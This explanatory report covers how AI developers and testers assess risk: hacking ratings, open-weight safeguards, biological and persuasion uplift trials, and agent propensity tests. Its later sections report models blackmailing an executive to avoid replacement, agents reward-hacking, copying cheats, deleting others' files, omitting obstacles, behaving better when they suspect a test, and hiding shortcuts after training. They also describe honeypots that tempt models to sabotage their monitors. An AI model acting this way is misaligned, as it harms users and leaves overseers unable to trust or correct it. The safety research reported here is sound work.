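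OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The company's own early tests had not ruled this out for Astra, and the institute believes its results support the rating for both models. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get round its refusals. In the company's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk, which it can do because it runs the model on its own computers.

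### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing material from training

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, could not rely on controlling accounts because it planned to publish its new model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November.

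The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had looked fairly harmless. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had them tested with their safeguards off so that refusals would not hide their ability.

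Moonshot then found that the new model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this rise to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to use the flaw to run code of its choosing.

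| Version | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Trained without removing the material | 90.5% |
| Released version | 81.0% |
| Predecessor, Kimi K3 | 33% |

The comparison between the first two rows is valuable because developers rarely publish one, and the result is rather discouraging. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable than its predecessor. A patient attacker would also get more than three attempts. OpenAI saw a similar result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several sets of biological training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut.

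This is probably because much of the hacking ability comes from training data that a developer wants to keep. A model that can repair complicated programs will also be able to find ways to break them. Moonshot might have reduced the hacking score further by removing ordinary coding data, but this would have made its product worse.

Moonshot argues that publishing a model's weights should not give people more hacking ability than closed models already offer, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its test was internal, so outsiders could not check the second claim directly. But the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a separate test on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June model that Epoch considers modestly better than Mythos Preview. Neither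 model completed the institute's hardest network. So about seven months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, anyone could download a model roughly as good at attacking networks.

### What open weights rule out

Many safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. Publishing the weights ends that control, because users can run and change their own copies.

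| Safeguard | Model that the developer runs | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users can try to talk the model round | Users can also train the refusals away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to every user | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring and banning accounts | The developer can see misuse and stop it | The developer sees nothing, and users need no account |
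| Access for vetted users only | The developer can check each applicant | Anyone with a copy can share it |
| Removing training material | Lowers the ability, perhaps only modestly | The same, but users can train the model on the material again |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | Existing copies keep working |

The developer can still refuse to publish, publish later, or try to make the model less capable. Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Waiting gives defenders time to prepare, but not much. The UK institute estimated in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

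Publishing the weights also has benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study how it works. Moonshot argues that defenders can use such a model to check old software that nobody else would pay to examine. These are good reasons to publish a model whose worst case is tolerable, so the estimate of that worst case has to be reliable.

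That estimate also has to allow for later improvements in elicitation, since an attacker two years from now could run today's weights in a much better harness.

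## Trials of how much a model helps people cause harm

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift trial measures this by giving some people the model and others only the ordinary resources. Testing the model on its own can't show how much it would help people like the four criminals in the hospital example.

These trials are slow and expensive, and by mid-2025 they were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic.

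### How a trial works

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Volunteers might produce a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, or write a plan that nobody will carry out. The researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or ordinary resources, usually the internet. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Scorers shouldn't know who had the model, because those who expect it to help may score its users generously.

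Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If a share *c* of people succeed without the model and a share *m* succeed with it, the difference is *m* − *c* and the ratio is *m*/*c*. A rise from 1% to 3% is a threefold uplift but a difference of 2 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a 1.5-fold uplift and a difference of 20 points. If a thousand people attempted each task, the first rise would mean 20 more successes and the second would mean 200. A developer estimating how much harm a model could add therefore needs the difference as well as the ratio.

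Unlike real attackers, volunteers in these trials don't have to buy materials without arousing suspicion, find somewhere to work, keep the project secret or use the weapon, so a trial can exaggerate how close they came to causing harm. A trial can also understate what a real attacker could do, because the attacker may have a year to spend, expert friends and a much stronger motive than volunteers paid by the hour. It is hard to know which of these errors is larger.

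### What a small trial can rule out

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by luck between repeated trials, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 75 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 75) ≈ 0.054

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference of 5 points, from about −6 to +16 points. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, and the developer could truthfully announce that the trial found no significant uplift. But the interval also includes an increase of 16 points, which would mean the model more than doubled the success rate.

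The researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15%, and few laboratories have room for that many.

A trial gives good evidence of safety only if the whole interval around the estimated uplift lies below the level that would worry the developer. As with risk tiers, the developer has to choose that level in advance.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

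Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked groups of 8 to 10 people to spend up to two days writing a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans against a list of the key steps.

The group without Claude scored 25% on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the score of the group without Claude. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic described Opus 4's performance as "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

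Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but the groups were tiny. If the ±13 points that Anthropic attached to both averages is the spread among nine participants, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true uplift could easily have been above 2.8. The ratio also could not have reached 5 once the control group had averaged 25%, because even perfect scores in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4.

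Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out serious uplift. Other tests supported this conclusion. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Under its own policy, Anthropic has to apply stricter protections if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below this threshold, so it released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, while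 Sonnet 4 stayed at level 2.

ASL-3 added filters that check requests and answers for a narrow class of weapons information, a wider system for detecting attempts to bypass them, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The filters target long, step-by-step help with weapons, not single facts anyone can look up. Anthropic called the decision to apply ASL-3 precautionary and kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

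### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work, which is much harder than writing a plan for it. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

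All the participants had internet access, and 77 of them could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody gave them instructions for the experiments or a list of materials to use. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples to keep the scoring blind.

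The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results were compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The interval for the difference in rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher, so models like these probably didn't enable large numbers of beginners to finish in the time allowed.

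The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The work was far harder than they or the experts they consulted had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results favoured the group with models. In that group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the AI models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is weak evidence of a modest benefit, and the range is fairly good evidence against a huge one.

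### Why plans and laboratory work can disagree

Opus 4 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, yet the two trials seem to point in opposite directions.

| | Anthropic's planning trial | The laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 to 10 in each group | 77 with models, 76 without |
| Time | Up to two days | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure | Average mark for a written plan | Share of people who completed three practical tasks |
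| With a model | 63% (Opus 4) | 5.2% |
| Without a model | 25% | 6.6% |
| Ratio | 2.53 | 0.79 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. A plan can get most of the marks despite an error that would make the experiment fail, so average marks can rise a long way before any more people succeed.

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by watching and doing. People have a hard time learning from text what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

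Beginners have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. An expert might have spotted these mistakes. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to order the right ones.

The length of a trial may also affect its result. A model can save a lot of searching over two days, but over eight weeks a determined person with a search engine can catch up. If so, the planning trial mostly measured speed. Speed still helps an attacker, but less than being able to do something they otherwise couldn't.

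Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to ask what was wrong with their work, and more skilled users might have got more help. The trial also provided the laboratory and materials. But it tested whether people could do the work, which the planning trial could not, so it deserves more weight as evidence of what beginners could achieve with models from mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

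### Judgements on the models of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed one of Anthropic's decisions about these thresholds, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the very specialised expertise needed to design and use a new weapon.

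Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, although the evidence about beginners is still uncertain. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 to develop the weapons CB-1 covers. An earlier trial gave mixed results. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that virology protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6, but that nobody produced a complete protocol.

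The argument since then has been about whether models reach CB-2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, because it had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models.

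Anthropic had teams of experts produce research reports with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

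These figures are weaker evidence of uplift than a randomised comparison would be, because they rely on people's guesses about how they would have done without the model, and such guesses are often wrong. The low feasibility scores are more persuasive, since graders could assess the reports directly.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents in detail, agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he notes that the company reworded CB-2 in August to cover only models that substitute for scarce human expertise, and worries that this leaves out other routes to a new weapon. Both complaints about the threshold seem fair, because a threshold without a number is hard for outsiders to check, especially if its wording changes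 between models.

### Trials of persuasion

Researchers can test manipulation more directly than weapons, because they can measure a person's opinion before and after a conversation. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, who was either an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a human.

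The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

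The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The interval for that difference extended only about 1.7 points either way, so this null result is much more informative than the one from the biology laboratory.

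Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation.

The participants had agreed to spend about 14 minutes discussing politics, which few people do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Some people with the normal version had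 a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The upper end of the 95% interval for the secret arguments was 0.069 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to rule out an effect a quarter as big as the open conversation's.

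The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics. Those who saw the arguments still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

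#### Which safeguards the results support

The two studies concern different attackers. In the first, a campaign or a fraudster could use someone else's model to persuade people, so the model's developer can intervene. The results support monitoring for accounts that run large numbers of persuasive conversations and restricting customers who build services to do this. Refusing to discuss politics would affect millions of users who aren't trying to persuade anyone, and the results don't support it. Limiting every answer to 50 words would remove the measured advantage but ruin the model for most other purposes.

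Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Making a model more accurate through better fact-checking would therefore protect people from false beliefs without making the model much less persuasive.

In the second study, the attacker is the company that runs the chatbot. Refusal training and filters offer little protection because the company controls them. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. Even secret persuasion has to appear in the answers, so auditors have a good chance of finding it.

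The small effect doesn't show that secret persuasion is safe. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study. A company willing to be less subtle might have a larger effect, although users would be more likely to notice. Neither study tested a chatbot that someone had treated as a close friend for years.

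### Acting on an inconclusive trial

Most uplift trials of weapons will probably be inconclusive, because they are small and success is rare. A developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards. One way to frame the decision is to compare the expected harm with the cost. If *p* is the probability that the model gives serious uplift, *H* is the harm that the safeguard would prevent if it does, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard, the developer should add it when

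*p* × *H* > *C*

A developer that sees a 10% chance (*p*) of serious uplift should add a safeguard if the harm prevented (*H*) would be more than ten times the safeguard's cost. The harm from a weapon that could start a pandemic would easily exceed that. Nobody knows *p* or *H* with any precision, but a developer can be wrong about them by a large factor and still reach the same decision.

Better evidence also takes a long time to produce, so a developer that waited for proof of uplift would often have replaced the model by the time the proof came out. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. While it was running, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, which the researchers had to add.

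There is some evidence that people with relevant skills try to use models to cause harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This supports having safeguards, though it doesn't show how much the model helped.

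Safeguards mostly hinder people with good reasons to ask. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced those models in June, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people doing unrelated tasks such as writing emails, so the share must have been much higher for biologists. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce these mistakes. Fable 5 still blocked riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology, which people need for work on vaccines and antidotes.

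A developer can reduce this drawback while keeping the protection. Anthropic lets organisations doing biomedical research apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This helps an established laboratory more than a student or a scientist in a country where Anthropic has few contacts.

If developers add a safeguard after every inconclusive trial, and trials are nearly always inconclusive, safeguards will accumulate regardless of what the models can do. Treating "no significant uplift" as proof of safety is worse, because a developer can get that result by running a small trial. Deciding in advance how much uplift would be worrying and when to review the safeguards would limit both problems.

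On this reasoning, Anthropic was right to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4, because the possible harm was enormous, the filters covered a narrow subject, and the company could remove them later. The laboratory trial doesn't show that the decision was a mistake, since it couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate either. The case for precaution is weaker for political persuasion, where the measured effects mostly fade and broad restrictions would interfere with ordinary conversation. It is stronger for a developer about to publish a model's weights, who can't add safeguards later if a better trial shows they're needed.

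## Testing how models behave as agents

Agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, can do harm that nobody asked for, as well as the deliberate harm studied in uplift trials. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounts. To test the agent's ability, testers would tell it to hide a missing €10,000 and see whether it fools an auditor. To test its compliance, they would pose as a dishonest manager who wants the money hidden and see whether the agent refuses. To test its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, they would ask it only to balance the books by five o'clock and watch what it does when €10,000 turns out to be missing.

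A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A model could refuse the dishonest manager every time and still invent an invoice for €10,000 to meet the deadline. Filtering requests wouldn't prevent the fake invoice, because the request that led to it was innocent.

Agents' propensity to cheat also inflates their scores on ability tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, audited 22 models' attempts at hacking puzzles. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the puzzles honestly. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the testing software.

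### Building a scenario

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse to save time. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

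A scenario like this starts with an ordinary goal. The testers then add a pressure, such as a deadline, or a temptation that makes misconduct the easiest way to reach the goal. They should also leave the agent an honest option, such as asking the other team about the file or reporting that it can't free enough space. Otherwise, the test would show little more than that the agent tries to finish its work.

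Testers then need a control version that is identical except that it lacks the temptation. In the cache example, they could add plenty of files that nobody needs. An agent that still deletes the other team's file is careless. An agent that deletes it only when nothing else will free enough space is sacrificing the other team's work to finish its own task, and that fault may need a different fix. The effect of the temptation is the rate of misconduct in the tempting version minus the rate in the control version.

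Models behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat both versions many times. With only five runs, they would usually miss misbehavior that occurs once in a hundred runs.

The last step is to score the agent's actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. An automated monitor reads the whole run, including the model's written reasoning, and labels individual actions. The institute tested the monitor on cheating that people had already found. Because the monitor can still miss some cases, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. CAISI, the American testing centre, had people confirm each successful cheat its own tool found. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cheats the tool missed.

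### From blackmail to everyday cheating

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported the best-known propensity tests, which placed 16 models from several developers in fictional workplace scenarios. In one, the model handled a company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and they knew of no such case in real use.

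Anthropic has since studied a less dramatic danger, in which a model secretly changes its work instead of refusing or raising a concern. The setting is a fictional safety project at an AI company, because developers increasingly give agents broad permission to edit code and run experiments. Several models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done. This is a much smaller problem than secret sabotage because people can reverse a change they know about.

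Gray Swan's comparison covers ordinary cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. This includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

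| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with published weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide how cheating is spread across them, which matters for choosing safeguards. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in each scenario. The first model may need only a restriction on one kind of task.

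Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes the full results.

### Cheating in teams

Most propensity tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.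 An agent cheated if it wrote its program to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of runs when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

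Vaid then changed one detail at a time to find the cause. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record ended with a note that auditors had overturned the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this.

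Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

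Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it was shown an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, 84 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3.5%. The true upper limit is probably higher, because Vaid usually repeated 14 problems six times each, and repeats of the same problem are not fully independent. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so a good score in one set-up may not carry over to another.

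### Tempting a model to sabotage its monitor

Google has tested whether its models would weaken the safeguards that monitor them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* calls the method a honeypot, the computer security term for a system that lures attackers. The researchers took coding tasks from the company's real safety research and planted no flaws in them. The tasks themselves gave the model a chance to do damage, for example by tampering with the program that monitors its reasoning.

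*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) found that Gemini models did not scheme unprompted in its honeypot tests, but sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when their instructions gave them a hidden goal or strongly encouraged them to pursue goals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

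These results cover only the temptations that Google tried. In an outside test in November, Argon agents that had been given an impossible task and told never to give up probed a real organisation's website, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026).

### When the model suspects a test

A propensity test is useful only if the agent behaves in it as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may lead the model to behave better than usual.

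The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Testers can also mix transcripts of tests with transcripts of real work and ask a model to tell them apart. A more direct method is to remove clues, such as an obviously invented company name, and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers who have a model's weights can train a probe, a small program that detects an idea in the model's internal activity. Vaid used one on a Llama model to look for the idea that cheating was permitted, and researchers can look for the idea of a test in the same way. None of these methods is complete, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

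*Agentic Misalignment* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This gap is a strong reason to distrust tests in which a model behaves well, although it doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model behave better, because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

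Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves at a rate *m* the rest of the time, the test will on average report

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*

If *a* is 90%, a measured rate of 1% means that the model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes its work is real. A perfect record is also weaker evidence. Normally, 300 clean runs would put the failure rate below about 1%, but the model believes its work is real in only 30 of these runs, and 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

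A model's suspicion that it is being watched undermines bad results less than good ones. If it cheats despite that suspicion, it will probably cheat at least as much when it suspects nothing. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks the testers want it to. In a comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a reader quotes one model as concluding that "this is a test of my deception capabilities that I should pass". Testers should therefore read the reasoning behind bad results as well as good ones.

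*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. The model may therefore have taken fewer improper actions partly because it knew it was being observed, but that would not easily explain why it more often failed to mention obstacles. The 0.8% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra deserves some caution for the same reason, although nobody has shown that the model recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests.

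### Do the testers manufacture the misconduct?

The blackmail scenario reveals to a model, in a single afternoon, that it is about to be replaced, who is responsible, and what that person is hiding. In a thriller, blackmail would be the predictable next step, and the human writing used to train models includes many thrillers. Sceptics can reasonably argue that such a test measures how well a model continues a story. Two findings support this argument. In Petri's early runs, some models tried to report a fictional employer for the harmless act of putting sugar in sweets. In Gram, another set of tests, removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions reduced sabotage by Gemini models.

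Control versions address part of the objection. Vaid's agents had the same kind of problem and the same rule in both versions, but their cheating rate was 94% when they saw an accepted cheat and 4% when they saw only honest work. A faulty software test is also an ordinary situation, unlike the plot of a thriller. In one experiment, artificial material weakened the effect. In 48 of 84 runs, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

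But a control version can't show how often the temptation arises outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Researchers have to look at unstaged cases to find out whether such misconduct matters in practice.

Some of the best examples of cheating come from ability tests, where it spoiled the testers' results. UK AISI found that all five leading models in its hacking tests cheated unprompted, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute asked them afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time. Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain every case, because The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions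 and then carrying them out anyway.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived people. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. Some of the incidents came from METR's own ability tests. What agents do in a test can also have real consequences. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a hacking test in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

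The objection is therefore strong against the blackmail figures, which are very weak evidence of how often an office agent will blackmail anyone. It is much weaker against tests of cheating, because agents cheat even in tests that nobody designed to tempt them. There is less evidence from customers' ordinary work, because outsiders can see very little of that work.

### Choosing a safeguard

If an agent cheats in many unrelated scenarios, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, the developer should probably retrain it, because restricting one tool after another would leave too many other ways to cheat. But retraining can teach a model to hide its misconduct. In a Google training run that Dragan and Popa describe, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention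 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that looked only for admissions of cheating would have thought the training had worked. After retraining, testers should use new scenarios and check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

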